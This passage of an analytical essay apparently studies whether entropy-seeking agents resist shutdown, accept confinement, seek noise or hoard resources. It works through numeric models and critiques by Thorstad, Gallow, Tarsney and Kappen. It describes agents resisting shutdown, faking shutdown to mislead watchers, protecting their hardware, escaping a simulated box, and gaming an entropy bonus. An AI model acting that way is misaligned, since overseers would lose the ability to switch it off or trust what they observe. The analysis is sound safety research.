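The rankings agree, but the MOP agent's preference is much stronger. Almost a quarter of the agents with random goals choose shutdown, because they happen to value the terminal state most and keep collecting its reward forever. The MOP agent chooses shutdown about once in 600 times, because no version of its objective gives a high value to being off.

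Path entropy and POWER agree because having alternatives raises both. Suppose an agent receives a new random bonus for each available action at every step, sees the current bonuses before choosing, and maximizes its expected discounted total. If the bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution with scale 1 and mean zero (a bell-like curve with a long upper tail), this agent assigns every state the same value as the MOP agent in the table does, and it chooses each action with the same probability as that agent. Path entropy therefore measures how well an agent could satisfy preferences that change randomly at every step, while POWER measures how well it could pursue one fixed goal.

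POWER and path entropy differ in how much they increase as options are added. If an agent can settle in any of n states with independent random rewards, as above, its POWER is n/(n + 1) for γ near 1. Going from 100 states to 10,000 raises it by only 1%, from 0.990 to 0.9999. If the agent can move freely among the states, its path entropy per step is ln n, which doubles from 4.6 to 9.2 nats. An agent with an ordinary goal therefore soon gains little from more states, while an entropy-seeking agent continues to gain. The two measures can also conflict when variety comes from noise or from actions that make no difference.

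In the counterexample, the branch with more POWER was optimal less often. An MOP agent with β = 0 can't have a similar mismatch between value and choice, because it chooses actions more often when the expected value of the next state is higher.

### From useful to catastrophic

Critics accept much of the mathematics and question what it predicts. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one:

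- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Arguments for catastrophic risk depend on the last claim, but usually show only that power is useful. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, yet Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* similarly points out that a billion dollars would be useful to almost anyone, but few people try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and probably fail.

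Thorstad also doubts that we can learn anything about an actual agent by permuting its goals. A person who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if the two values were swapped. It doesn't follow that this person could easily have been a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes doesn't make that more likely. The objection is strong against a plain count of reward functions but weaker against Krakovna and Kramar, who exclude the goals that training rules out, though they still treat the remaining goals as equally likely.

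Another of Thorstad's objections uses a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move freely within the network but can never leave it. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it. Thorstad argues that either developers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sophisticated agent would notice that these states are much alike and treat them as one. In the second case, counting states was a poor guide to the agent's behavior. This is a good objection, because the theorems do depend on how finely the model divides up the world.

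### What can be predicted about an agent with unknown goals

Tarsney and Gallow both start with a rational agent whose goals are random, but they reach different conclusions. Tarsney assumes that no outcome is favored in advance, that no region of possible goals is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. An agent has more power in a situation where it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over final outcomes. If one situation offers every distribution that another does and some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it, and is almost certain to if the extra ones extend the range in every direction.

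Survival usually fits this pattern, because a dead agent can bring about only one distribution, and a living agent could normally bring about the same one by doing nothing. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict a random agent's choice between every pair.

An example with ten possible outcomes illustrates his proof. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4 and leaves each of the rest at 1/12. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the other nine prefers the first option. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives that outcome a 1/4 chance instead of 1/9. Which option gives more power therefore depends on the agent's goal. Tarsney adds that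 almost every agent would want near-absolute power, so instrumental convergence predicts more about an AI that has a real chance of getting it than about one surrounded by strong rivals.

Gallow's agent can care about how it reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. An AI that wants to calculate digits of π might dislike interrupting its work to seize resources. Gallow assumes that every complete way the world could turn out has the same expected appeal, that the appeal is as likely to be above this average as below it by any given amount, and that how much the agent likes one world is independent of how much it likes another. In a one-off choice between two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one secures its survival. Gallow and Tarsney disagree in large part because Tarsney's agent values only final outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.

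Gallow still finds that agents with random desires are biased toward actions that leave less to chance, toward keeping their desires, and toward actions that lead to more choices later. To illustrate the last bias, suppose an agent can take today's prize or wait and choose one of nine others, and each of the ten is equally likely to be its favorite. If it chooses what seems best at each stage, it takes today's prize only one time in ten. But these biases can conflict, because plans with more choices are often less predictable. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow wrote that it was hard to tell which bias would be stronger. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* also contests the bias toward keeping one's desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

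A bias toward later choices isn't a bias toward self-preservation. In Gallow's example, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a 1/6 chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Because playing leads to more possible choices, an agent with random desires is biased toward playing.

Clark replies that the argument for resisting shutdown doesn't depend on desires being random, because an early shutdown makes any goal that takes time less likely to be achieved. Clark concedes that this shows only the direction of the incentive, and that predicting behavior would require knowing its size.

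### Which objections survive when open options are the final goal

Several of these objections don't apply to an MOP agent. Its objective is known, so we don't need to permute goals. It also assigns every state a number, so Tarsney's problem of unrankable situations doesn't arise. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that instrumental convergence needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. MOP's value equation provides one.

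A pure MOP agent that finds power useful will also usually pursue it, because it has none of the other values that lead Thorstad to leave the bank alone. It still won't pursue an option that closes off more options than it opens. If developers add other objectives, the agent may find power useful without pursuing it, depending on how the objectives are weighted.

Whether shutdown avoidance would lead to catastrophe remains as uncertain as before. Avoiding shutdown doesn't require disempowering humanity, and an agent might have more options with people around than without them. Tarsney notes that gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from others. For example, if everyone at a table will accept whatever pizza anyone suggests, each of them has complete power over the order. An agent does conflict with people who want to switch it off, because their control limits its future options, but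 that doesn't settle how much power it would take from them.

A modified form of Gallow's roulette example applies to an MOP agent. If the safe option leaves the agent with only one thing to do forever, that option is worth no more than death, and at γ = 0.9 the agent plays roulette 72% of the time. If the safe option instead leaves two choices at every later step, the agent plays 20% of the time at γ = 0.9 and about 6 times in a million at γ = 0.99. The bias Gallow describes against leaving things to chance disappears when β = 0 and reverses when β is positive.

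Dreamland works better on an MOP agent than on the agents for which Thorstad designed it. An MOP agent can't dismiss the network as a trick, because it counts actions as distinct even if they hardly matter. Suppose that it has four equally good actions at every step outside, ten inside, and one chance to enter. At γ = 0.9, it stays out only about once in 3,800 times. Entering would keep it from interfering with people afterward, but the agent still wouldn't be willing to be switched off, because Dreamland is worth something to it only while running. Before entering, it would also have reason to protect the computer that runs Dreamland.

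The main limitation of the direct argument is that it applies only if somebody builds an agent with this objective. Thorstad's demand for evidence about training therefore still applies, but the question is now whether any real system maximizes path entropy, even approximately.

### Tests on language models

Shutdown tests on language models don't answer that question, because developers don't train these models to maximize path entropy. A model that avoids shutdown in such a test might do so to finish its task or because it learned the behavior from text, and one that complies might be following instructions. As of August 2026, Clark considers it an open question whether frontier models even represent shutdown internally as a bad outcome. A proper test would need an agent trained on the entropy objective, a working off switch, and a way to vary how far ahead the agent plans.

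## Whether more diverse paths mean more control

At the fork, path entropy and POWER ranked the three branches in the same order. Agreement was easy there because every path depended on the agent's choices and every choice led to a definite state. But more paths don't imply more power when the paths differ only through chance, or only in which of several useless actions the agent takes. An agent can then face many possible paths while controlling almost nothing.

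### Attraction to noise

An MOP agent values unpredictable outcomes only if β, the weight on state entropy, is above zero. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the effect of β in a grid of four five-by-five rooms. The agent can stay put or move to any of the eight neighboring cells. It uses one unit of energy per step, can store 100 units, and dies when it runs out. Each room has food in one corner, and in this experiment a single visit refills the agent's energy. In one room, which is noisy, the agent randomly stays put or moves to a neighboring cell, whatever action it chooses.

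Agents spent more time in the noisy room when β was larger and less when the discount factor γ was larger. An agent with β above zero could be drawn to the room or repelled by it, depending on γ.

Far-sighted agents avoid the noisy room because they can't steer toward food there. If we ignore the doors, an agent drifting in that room returns to the food corner every 42 steps on average, but it sometimes stays away longer than the 100 steps that a full store allows.

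Suppose an agent must choose permanently between two rooms. The quiet room is perfectly safe and offers nine actions with predictable results. In the noisy room, each of the nine actions leads to nine equally likely places, but every step carries the same risk of death. With α = 1, each step in the noisy room yields 1 + β times as much entropy as a step in the quiet one. The noisy room has the higher value only if the risk per step is below roughly β(1 − γ)/γ. With β = 0.3, the agent tolerates a risk of about 1 in 30 at γ = 0.9, but only 1 in 330 at γ = 0.99.

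Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also made half of the cart-and-pole track noisy. On the right half, each force the agent applied had probability η of failing to act on the cart at all. With γ = 0.99, agents spent more time on the right as β increased, whatever the failure rate. Agents with β = 0 spent less time there as failures became more common. At β = 1, the time on the right was greatest at an intermediate failure rate. This makes sense because the result of a push is least predictable when it fails half the time, while control over the pole worsens steadily as η rises. For some values of β and η, the time spent on the right shortened the agent's life considerably, so an attraction to noise can weaken the drive to survive.

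Their experiment with a simulated four-legged robot varied the danger of noise without changing the entropy it added. On half of the ground, random errors shifted the measurements of the robot's body up or down by a fixed percentage, and larger errors made the robot more likely to fall. With 1% errors, agents with β = 0 had no clear preference, and those with β above zero favored the noisy half. With errors of 5% or 7%, agents with β at or near zero avoided the noisy half, but the preference for it still grew with β.

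None of this entropy gives the agent control. In a noisy room that it can't leave, the agent collects the average of the rewards there, whatever it does. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the room's POWER is 1/2, the same as being off. An agent with β above zero might even accept a cell where it has only one action, if a screen there showed a random number from one to a million at every step. At β = 0.3, the screen is worth 4.1 nats per step, compared with 2.2 nats for choosing among nine predictable moves.

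### Actions that change nothing

Setting β to zero removes the attraction to noise, but the agent still counts useless actions as much as useful ones. For example, an agent might always have nine moves in a world where it can roam freely, but 100 buttons that do nothing in a cell. Choosing at random yields ln 100 = 4.6 nats of action entropy per step in the cell and ln 9 = 2.2 in the free world. Adding state entropy back wouldn't help, because the results of actions are fully predictable in both places.

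Given one permanent choice between the two, an MOP agent that counts only action entropy (α = 1, β = 0) stays free about once in 2.6 billion times at γ = 0.9. With only ten buttons, the agent still usually gives up its freedom, staying free 28% of the time at γ = 0.9 and about once in 34,000 times at γ = 0.99.

The earlier argument against confinement assumed that confinement only removes actions. Removing actions still never raises the value of a state, but that theorem doesn't apply to a cell that also adds new ones. New actions are easy to supply for software, which could, for example, write any of a thousand different strings to a file that nobody reads.

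The agent would still resist shutdown. If people ask it to shut down permanently and resisting always works, it complies with about one in 387 million requests in the free world at γ = 0.9, and one in 10¹⁸ in the cell. An agent that resists shutdown can therefore still be easy to confine, though confining this one would make it resist shutdown more strongly.

The model's builder decides whether useless actions count. In the four-room grid, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues don't let the agent choose a move into a wall, so it has only four actions in a corner. They also ran a version in which the agent has nine actions in every cell while it is alive. A sealed cell one square wide is worth no more than death under the first rule, but under the second it offers as much action entropy per step as the open floor.

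### Kappen's objection and the walls

Causal entropic forces face a more basic problem, which is Kappen's objection that the force is zero when the random kicks have the same strength everywhere. In one dimension, a kick with variance ν adds

½ ln(2πν) + ½ nats

to the path entropy at each step. Neither the particle's position nor the forces acting on it appear in this expression, so only differences in ν could make one starting point better than another.

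Wissner-Gross and Freer's force formula, a weighted average over the possible first kicks, gives the same answer. With constant noise, equally strong kicks to the left and right are equally likely, and the later steps add the same entropy after either one, so their contributions cancel.

Kappen also considered continuous time, where the path entropy diverges as the time step shrinks toward zero, so one has to compare the path probabilities with those of some reference motion. The resulting relative entropy can vary from place to place and might produce a force, but its value depends on the reference motion, which Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify.

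The original result might still hold if walls eliminated some paths. Wissner-Gross and Freer's derivation suggests that they do, because it gives zero probability to paths that leave the allowed region. Kappen replies that the collisions in their simulations are elastic, meaning that the particle bounces off the wall without losing energy. Each bounce replaces a path with its mirror image, so the walls don't eliminate any paths.

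How walls are treated makes a large difference even in a tiny example. Suppose a particle in a row of five cells moves left or right at random four times.

- **Bouncing walls:** A push into the wall leaves the particle in the end cell. Every step has two possible results, so the path entropy is 4 ln 2 = 2.77 nats from every cell.
- **Absorbing walls:** A particle that hits a wall stops for good. The path entropy is 2.60 nats from the middle cell and 1.65 from an end cell.
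- **Forbidden paths:** Paths that would leave the row don't count, and all the others are equally likely. There are 12 paths from the middle cell (2.48 nats) and six from an end cell (1.79 nats).

Only absorbing walls and forbidden paths push the particle toward the center. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* also gives all available paths equal probability. Kappen's objection doesn't apply to that version, but that version measures something different because the probabilities no longer come from kicks of a fixed strength.

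Kappen's point about mirror images holds if a path records momentum as well as position, as it does in Wissner-Gross and Freer's definition. Momentum distinguishes a particle that bounced off a wall from one that reached the same place directly. If a path recorded only position, different kicks near a wall could lead to the same place, and path entropy would be lower there. That case fits Kappen's exception for systems in which an observer sees only some of the variables. Wissner-Gross and Freer don't mention needing such a restriction.

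Wissner-Gross and Freer don't appear to have published a reply to Kappen. Their simulated particle did move to the center, so if Kappen is right, the software differed from the model they described, perhaps in how it handled walls or estimated path entropy. Until someone identifies the difference, the simulation is weak evidence for any general claim about intelligence.

The five-cell example is also relevant to Wissner-Gross's claim that AIs would resist being boxed. Absorbing walls, which resemble shutdown, repel the particle, but bouncing walls, which resemble confinement, have no effect on it. With bouncing walls, a row of two cells has the same path entropy as a row of a thousand, so the formula gives an AI no reason to escape a box unless something inside it ends paths.

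Kappen's objection largely doesn't apply to MOP, because the agent chooses its own action probabilities and can have more actions in one state than in another. But in an open space that is the same everywhere, an MOP agent also has no reason to prefer one action over another, so it walks at random.

### Empowerment as a measure of control

Empowerment corrects for both noise and useless actions. For a single action A that leads to a state S′, it is the largest possible value of

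I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A)

over all ways of choosing the action. The first term on the right measures the variety of results. The second measures the variety that remains once we know the action, which is noise. Useless actions add nothing, since they don't make the results more varied. Because the measure concerns only what the agent could do, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare using it to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that is left.

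The same quantity appears inside path entropy. When action and state entropy have equal weight (α = β = 1), the entropy of one step is exactly

H(A) + H(S′|A) = I(A; S′) + H(A|S′) + H(S′|A)

The first term on the right is control, the second is variety in the agent's actions that can't be inferred from the results, and the third is noise. In the free world, with its nine predictable moves, path entropy is 2.2 nats, all of it control. In the middle of the noisy room it is 4.4 nats, half from actions that can't be inferred from the results and half from noise. In the button cell it is 4.6 nats, all from such actions. The free world has the lowest path entropy of the three and is the only one with any control.

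Partial noise has the same effect, but smaller. If each of the nine moves works half the time and otherwise leads to one of the nine places at random, path entropy rises from 2.2 to 3.8 nats, while empowerment falls from 2.2 to 0.6.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that a negative β would make MOP approximate empowerment, though they don't explore this case. At β = −1 the agent would avoid noise, but it would still be fully rewarded for the useless buttons. A negative β would also remove a main reason to expect the agent to resist shutdown, because some states would be worth less than being off. An agent stuck with a single action that has nine equally likely results would lose 2.2 nats at every step. If it were offered permanent shutdown at γ = 0.9, the odds would be 387 million to one that it would accept.

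Empowerment is never negative, and it is zero when the agent is off, so an agent that maximizes it avoids shutdown as long as it can keep some influence over what happens. But it treats the button cell in the opposite way to an MOP agent. It tries to stay out because the cell has zero empowerment. If it is trapped inside, being switched off makes no difference to its empowerment, which is already zero.

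The MOP calculations of how strongly an agent resists shutdown don't carry over to empowerment because, as Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues explain, the empowerment of a path isn't the sum of the empowerment of its steps. Researchers usually have the agent look a fixed number of actions ahead and move to the neighboring state with the highest empowerment, so an agent that looks five actions ahead won't react to a shutdown ten steps away.

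An agent can also have control without using it in varied ways. In the four-room grid, an agent that looked five actions ahead alternated between the food and the middle of a room, where it could reach the most places. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote found a similar contrast in a grid with two uncertain food sources. Their empowerment agent mostly stayed near one source, while the MOP agent kept switching between them.

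Empowerment is flawed too, because it counts trivial effects as much as important ones. If each of the 100 buttons lit a different lamp, an agent looking one action ahead would have 4.6 nats of empowerment in the cell, again more than in the free world. Shah and Tiomkin (2026) object in *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production* that designers have to choose which variables such measures cover, and that this choice biases the agent. If a designer left out the lamps, the agent would have more empowerment in the free world than in the cell. POWER depends on a similar choice, because lamps raise it only if the agent's possible goals include having a particular lamp lit.

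### What each measure supports

The table compares agents that each pursue only one measure, assuming that being off is an absorbing state. POWER was designed to describe situations, so the last row describes a hypothetical agent that moves toward states with higher POWER.

| Measure | Permanent shutdown | Confinement | Noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action entropy | Avoids it if staying on leaves a choice of actions | Avoids it only if the cell offers less choice; useless buttons can make the cell attractive | Not attracted; avoids noise that threatens survival |
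| State entropy | Avoids it if staying on leaves some outcomes unpredictable | Avoids it only if the cell is more predictable than the outside | Attracted, unless the noise threatens later entropy |
| Empowerment | Avoids it if staying on leaves some influence | Avoids it if the cell leaves less influence over what the agent perceives | Avoids noise that weakens its influence |
| POWER | Avoids it if staying on leaves a choice between states | Avoids it if the cell makes it harder to reach states that goals might favor | Avoids noise that makes those states harder to reach |

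## How shutdown and walls appear in the agent's model

An agent's response to shutdown and confinement depends on how its model represents them. In the calculations so far, shutdown was permanent, nothing that happened afterward counted, and being off had a value of exactly zero. A designer can change any of these assumptions, sometimes without noticing, and some changes turn an agent that almost never complies with shutdown into one that almost always does.

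### Pauses and restarts

Take the earlier agent, which has four equally good actions at every step, counts only action entropy, and has one action for complying and one for resisting. Now suppose that complying switches it off for n steps, after which it resumes with all four actions. It loses a choice worth ln 4 nats at each of those steps, discounted by how far away the step is, so

P(comply) = 1 / (1 + 4^m), where m = γ + γ² + … + γⁿ

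At γ = 0.9, the agent accepts a one-step pause 22% of the time and a ten-step pause 0.03% of the time.

| Length of shutdown | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 step | 1 in 3 | 1 in 4.5 | 1 in 4.9 |
| 10 steps | 1 in 5 | 1 in 3,383 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 100 steps | 1 in 5 | 1 in 262,000 | 1 in 6 × 10³⁷ |
| Permanent | 1 in 5 | 1 in 262,145 | 1 in 4 × 10⁵⁹ |

Foresight makes the agent much more averse to long pauses but only slightly more averse to short ones. A one-step pause takes away at most one choice among four, so the agent complies at least one time in five however far ahead it looks. But whether a pause is short depends on the length of a step. For an agent that acts once a second, an hour-long pause lasts 3,600 steps, which at γ = 0.9 is practically the same as a permanent one.

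Whether the agent complies also depends on whether it expects to be restarted. If it thinks a one-step pause and a permanent shutdown are equally likely, its chance of complying is 1 in 956 at γ = 0.9. If it is 90% sure of the one-step pause, the chance is 8.5%. The chance is again 1 in 956 if the agent is sure it will restart after one step but expects to have only two of its four actions afterward. An agent that tolerates a pause may therefore still resist one that it expects people to use to restrict its actions.

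Some reinforcement learning software treats the end of an episode as a restart. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) describes earlier work that applies a "reset cost" and treats a new starting state as the next state. If the reset cost were zero and the starting state as good as any other, our agent would comply half the time. With a reset cost of 1 nat, it would comply 27% of the time.

Termination can also affect only part of the objective. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an absorbing state from "virtual termination", in which the agent stops earning reward but continues to act, and the randomness of its actions still counts toward the objective. An agent that maximized only action entropy would lose nothing from virtual termination.

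The difference between permanent and temporary shutdown can also matter for safety. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) represents shutdown by "safe states" that the agent can never leave. It proves that if all nearly optimal agents shut down promptly in one environment, nearly optimal agents also do so in a sufficiently similar one, provided that they don't "play dead". An agent plays dead by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state, and the agent may then never shut down.

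An MOP agent has a strong reason to fake shutdown. At γ = 0.9, if it can either shut down for real or lie still for ten steps and then resume its four actions, it chooses to lie still about 99% of the time. People watching during those ten steps might think it had shut down.

### Shutdown as one path among many

If all paths up to a fixed horizon are equally likely, as in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, the chance of shutdown is the fraction of those paths that include it.

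Suppose that at every step an agent can make one of four moves or switch itself off, and that being off has only one continuation. With a horizon of one step there are five paths, one of which is "off". Each further step multiplies the total by four and adds one, because each of the four moves leads to a full set of later paths and "off" still leads to just one. The agent therefore switches itself off at the first step with probability 1/5, 1/21 and 1/85 for horizons of one, two and three steps, and about 1 in 1.4 million for ten steps.

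Shutdown remains possible in this model, and a quarter of the ten-step paths end with the agent off. Nearly all of these switch off in the last two steps, when switching off rules out few further paths. Only about 1 path in 4,000 switches off in the first five steps. An agent that planned once and followed its plan to the end would therefore become more likely to switch off as the end approached. If it planned ten steps ahead again at every step, as a system under a causal entropic force does, it would never get closer to the end of its planning horizon, and its chance of switching off would stay at 1 in 1.4 million per step.

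### Where zero lies

When an agent chooses from a list of actions, the entropy of its choice is never negative, so no state is worth less than being off, which is worth zero. But a robot arm chooses from a continuous range, where entropy can be negative. If the range has width w, the entropy is highest when all positions are equally likely, and it then equals ln w. This maximum is negative when w is less than 1.

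Suppose the arm can move to any point along half a meter. Measured in meters, its action entropy is at most ln 0.5, or −0.69 nats per step. If the software still gives "off" a value of zero, staying on is worth less than being off. With γ = 0.9 and one action each for complying with and resisting permanent shutdown, the agent complies 99.8% of the time. Changing only the unit to decimeters makes the width of the range 5 and raises the maximum entropy to 1.61 nats per step. The agent then complies about once in two million times.

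Giving "off" a value of zero is only a convention here. A continuous policy that always picks exactly the same position has an entropy of minus infinity, so treating "off" as one exact action would make it infinitely bad. A better solution is to count only positions that the agent can tell apart. At a resolution of one centimeter, half a meter contains 50 positions, which give 3.9 nats whatever unit of length is used. Being off is again worth ln 1 = 0, so the agent resists shutdown. The attraction to shutdown is therefore an error in how entropy is calculated rather than a property of entropy-seeking agents, but a robot whose software contains that error would still be drawn to shutdown.

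This problem occurs in practice with soft actor-critic, a widely used learning algorithm that adds an entropy bonus to the reward for a task. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) points out that the agent receives the bonus only until an episode ends. A positive bonus therefore discourages the agent from finishing, and a negative one encourages it to finish early.

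They demonstrated the first effect on a chain of five positions. The agent lost 0.05 points per step until it reached the far end, which ended the episode. Its actions were numbers between −1 and 1, so acting at random gave an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. With a weight of 0.2, the entropy bonus was about 0.14 points per step, which turned the loss into a gain of 0.09. The agent rarely learned to reach the end. If the actions had run from −0.25 to 0.25, the bonus would have been −0.14 per step, giving the agent an extra reason to end the episode quickly.

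Yu and colleagues also trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk, with a penalty of 100 points for falling. In one failed run, the robot did the splits and stayed there, which kept the episode going while it collected the entropy bonus. The bonus later shrank to almost nothing, but the robot took a long time to unlearn the behavior. This is some of the clearest experimental evidence that an entropy term can make an agent prolong its activity at the expense of its task.

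Negative entropy is common in soft actor-critic software. In *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025), the default entropy target is −2. An agent held at that entropy, with no other reward, would get a lower total by staying on than by shutting down.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained their four-legged robot with soft actor-critic, setting all task rewards to zero. The robot entered an absorbing state if its torso touched the ground or rose too high, and it learned to stay up and walk around. By the same reasoning, it should have learned to fall over if the software had expressed its actions on a narrow enough scale. The robot's survival is therefore weaker evidence for a survival instinct than the grid-world results, where the agent chose its actions from a list.

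Programmers can choose how much the end of an episode is worth to the agent. *Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding* (2024) describes the usual convention, in which the agent receives the reward for its last step and nothing afterward. It also mentions an alternative in which the agent keeps receiving that last reward forever. For an entropy-seeking agent, this could make being off as valuable as being on.

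Adding a constant to the reward at every step can matter just as much. It doesn't change which policy is best if every policy runs for the same length of time, but it can if the policy affects when the agent stops. Milosevic and colleagues give the example of an agent that repeatedly chooses between stopping and continuing for a reward of 0.4, with a bonus for acting randomly. When they measure randomness relative to a fair coin, which subtracts ln 2 nats from the bonus at every decision, the best policy continues 71% of the time. Without the subtraction, it continues 98% of the time. Gunter and colleagues cite a more extreme case from 2016, in which every reward is negative except in a death state, where it is zero, so the agent goes there as soon as it can.

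Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. One removes the entropy bonus from the agent's estimate of future value and uses it only to choose the current action. The other subtracts the bonus's running average, so that its mean is about zero. With either change, the agent learned to finish the chain. Either would also remove most of a pure entropy-seeker's reason to stay on.

### Whose motion counts

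After a machine is switched off, its own actions stop varying, but people still walk past it and the weather still changes. An agent that counted the paths of the whole world would therefore count more than one possible path following shutdown.

The existing models don't treat this consistently. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated a mouse that avoids a cat, and included the cat's position in the model's state. When the cat catches the mouse, the model enters an absorbing state, so the cat stops moving too. That didn't matter in their experiment, which counted only action entropy. If they had also counted state entropy, the mouse would have had an extra reason to stay alive, because the cat's movements would have added entropy only while the mouse was alive.

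Wissner-Gross and Freer separate a system, whose paths count, from its environment, whose paths they average out. Yet they also suggest that intelligent agents maximize the diversity of future paths "of their worlds". In their simulations, random kicks act directly only on the parts that the entropic force controls. If shutdown stopped those kicks, the whole simulated world would follow a single path. If shutdown turned off only the entropic force, the kicks would continue and path entropy would stay the same, because their formula leaves out any later steering by that force. Under their theory, a system therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown only if it would be immobilized.

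Counting the entropy of the surroundings doesn't necessarily make an agent more willing to be switched off. Suppose an MOP agent gives equal weight to action and state entropy, and its surroundings move to one of nine equally likely states at every step, whether it is on or off. At γ = 0.9, being on is worth 35.8 nats and being off is worth 22.0. The surroundings add the same amount to both values, so the difference is 13.9 nats, the same as when only the agent's actions counted, and the agent still complies only once in 262,145 times.

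The answer changes only if switching the machine off changes how the world varies. Path entropy rises with the size of random fluctuations (*Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, 2024). A machine that dampens fluctuations, such as a temperature controller, might therefore lower the world's path entropy by running.

Suppose the agent holds its surroundings in a single state while it runs, and shutdown lets them vary among nine as before. Being on is now worth 13.9 nats and being off 22.0, and the agent complies 1,478 times out of 1,479. This happens only if the agent can't stop controlling its surroundings while it runs. If it can, it will leave them alone and stay on, which again gives it 35.8 nats. An agent that counts world paths would accept shutdown for this reason only if it couldn't add as much variety by running as by stopping.

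### Walls and exits

A wall, like shutdown, removes paths from the model. In Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulation of a particle in a box, the causal entropic force pushed the particle toward the center. Without the force, the particle's average position would also drift toward the center, but its most likely position would stay where it started.

If we set aside Kappen's objection that the formula in "Causal Entropic Forces" gives no force here, the particle moves away from the walls, which isn't an attempt to escape. Paths that leave the box have zero probability, so the world outside adds nothing to the path entropy, however large it is. The force can't point out of the box unless the model contains an exit.

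The earlier row of five cells shows the difference. Here, we use the version where paths through a wall don't count, again with four moves. The table gives the number of paths from each cell when both ends are closed and when the right end opens onto a long corridor.

| Starting cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both ends closed | 6 | 9 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Right end open | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 16 |

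In the closed row, path entropy is highest in the middle. With the opening, it rises toward the exit, so the force from the middle cell points toward the exit. This happens only if the exit is within the horizon. With a horizon of two steps, there are four paths from the middle cell whether the right end is open or closed.

The grid worlds fit this account. In Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' four-room grid world, openings connected the rooms, and over time the MOP agent entered all four. The outer walls had no openings, so the experiment couldn't show whether the agent would try to leave the arena.

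Leaving an exit out of an agent's model removes its reason to escape, but the agent may still get out by chance. Suppose a cell offers two ordinary actions and a third that opens the door to a world with four actions per step. At γ = 0.9, an MOP agent that knows this takes the third action 47% of the time at each step. An agent that wrongly believes the third action does nothing still takes it a third of the time, because it values variety. After five steps, the first agent is out 96% of the time and the second 87%.

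Wissner-Gross and Freer's tool-use simulation comes closer to a real escape, although the agent frees another object rather than itself. A large disc, representing an animal, was too big to enter a narrow tube that held a small disc, and a second small disc lay outside. Under the causal entropic force, the large disc knocked the second disc into the tube, where it hit the trapped disc and released it. The large disc could then push the freed disc around directly, which added to the variety of paths.

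This shows that the force can overcome a barrier indirectly when the model includes what lies on the other side. In the cooperation puzzle, two discs in separate compartments pulled on a string together to bring an out-of-reach object to them, and neither left its compartment. The simulations therefore support a drive to bring more objects within reach, which may or may not require leaving an enclosure.

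### The pogo stick

The only reported case of an entropy-seeking program breaking out of something is an anecdote Wissner-Gross told io9. An early version of the balancing experiment used an agent on a pogo stick, and the agent could "break" the simulation by pushing up and down repeatedly in a particular way. He compared this to an AI trying to break out of its box to increase its future freedom of action, though he qualified the comparison with "in some mathematical sense".

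The interview doesn't cover what broke or how often, and the pogo stick isn't among the four examples in the 2013 paper. The repeated pushes may have built up energy until the simulator's approximations failed and the agent could move in ways its programmers hadn't intended. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that agents could estimate the force by sampling possible futures. If the program did this with the same simulator, the sampled futures would have included the faulty motions, which might have looked unusually varied.

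On that explanation, the program used an exit that its model already contained, so it didn't need any idea of a world outside the simulation or any wish to reach one. The anecdote would still be a warning, because the simulator's walls weren't where the programmers thought they were. But it can't support the general claim that intelligence resists being boxed. A test of that claim would compare the same agent in a sealed box and in a box with a known flaw, and record whether it reached the flaw more often than random motion would.

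## How strongly an entropy-seeking agent wants resources

The argument for resource-seeking shows only that an entropy-seeking agent gathers enough energy or money to keep acting. People could live alongside an agent that stops there fairly easily, but one that keeps accumulating will sooner or later take things that people need. Simulated agents have mostly gathered only enough to keep acting, but none of the experiments gave them a chance to hoard.

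### Eating and leaving

The basic evidence comes from a four-room grid world. In the main version, the agent can store 100 units of energy and gains 10 for each step on a food square, so an agent with five units left has to stay for about eleven steps to fill up. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that the agent went to the food with little or no variation when its energy was low and roamed through all four rooms when it had more.

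The researchers compared the MOP agent with one that received a reward for every step it stayed alive, plus a tiny bonus for food. This agent acted at random 45% of the time, a rate they chose so that it would live as long as the MOP agent. It spent most of its time near one food source, whereas the MOP agent left its food once it had enough energy to do so. The MOP agent treated food as "derivative", which is how Kiefer describes reward in MOP.

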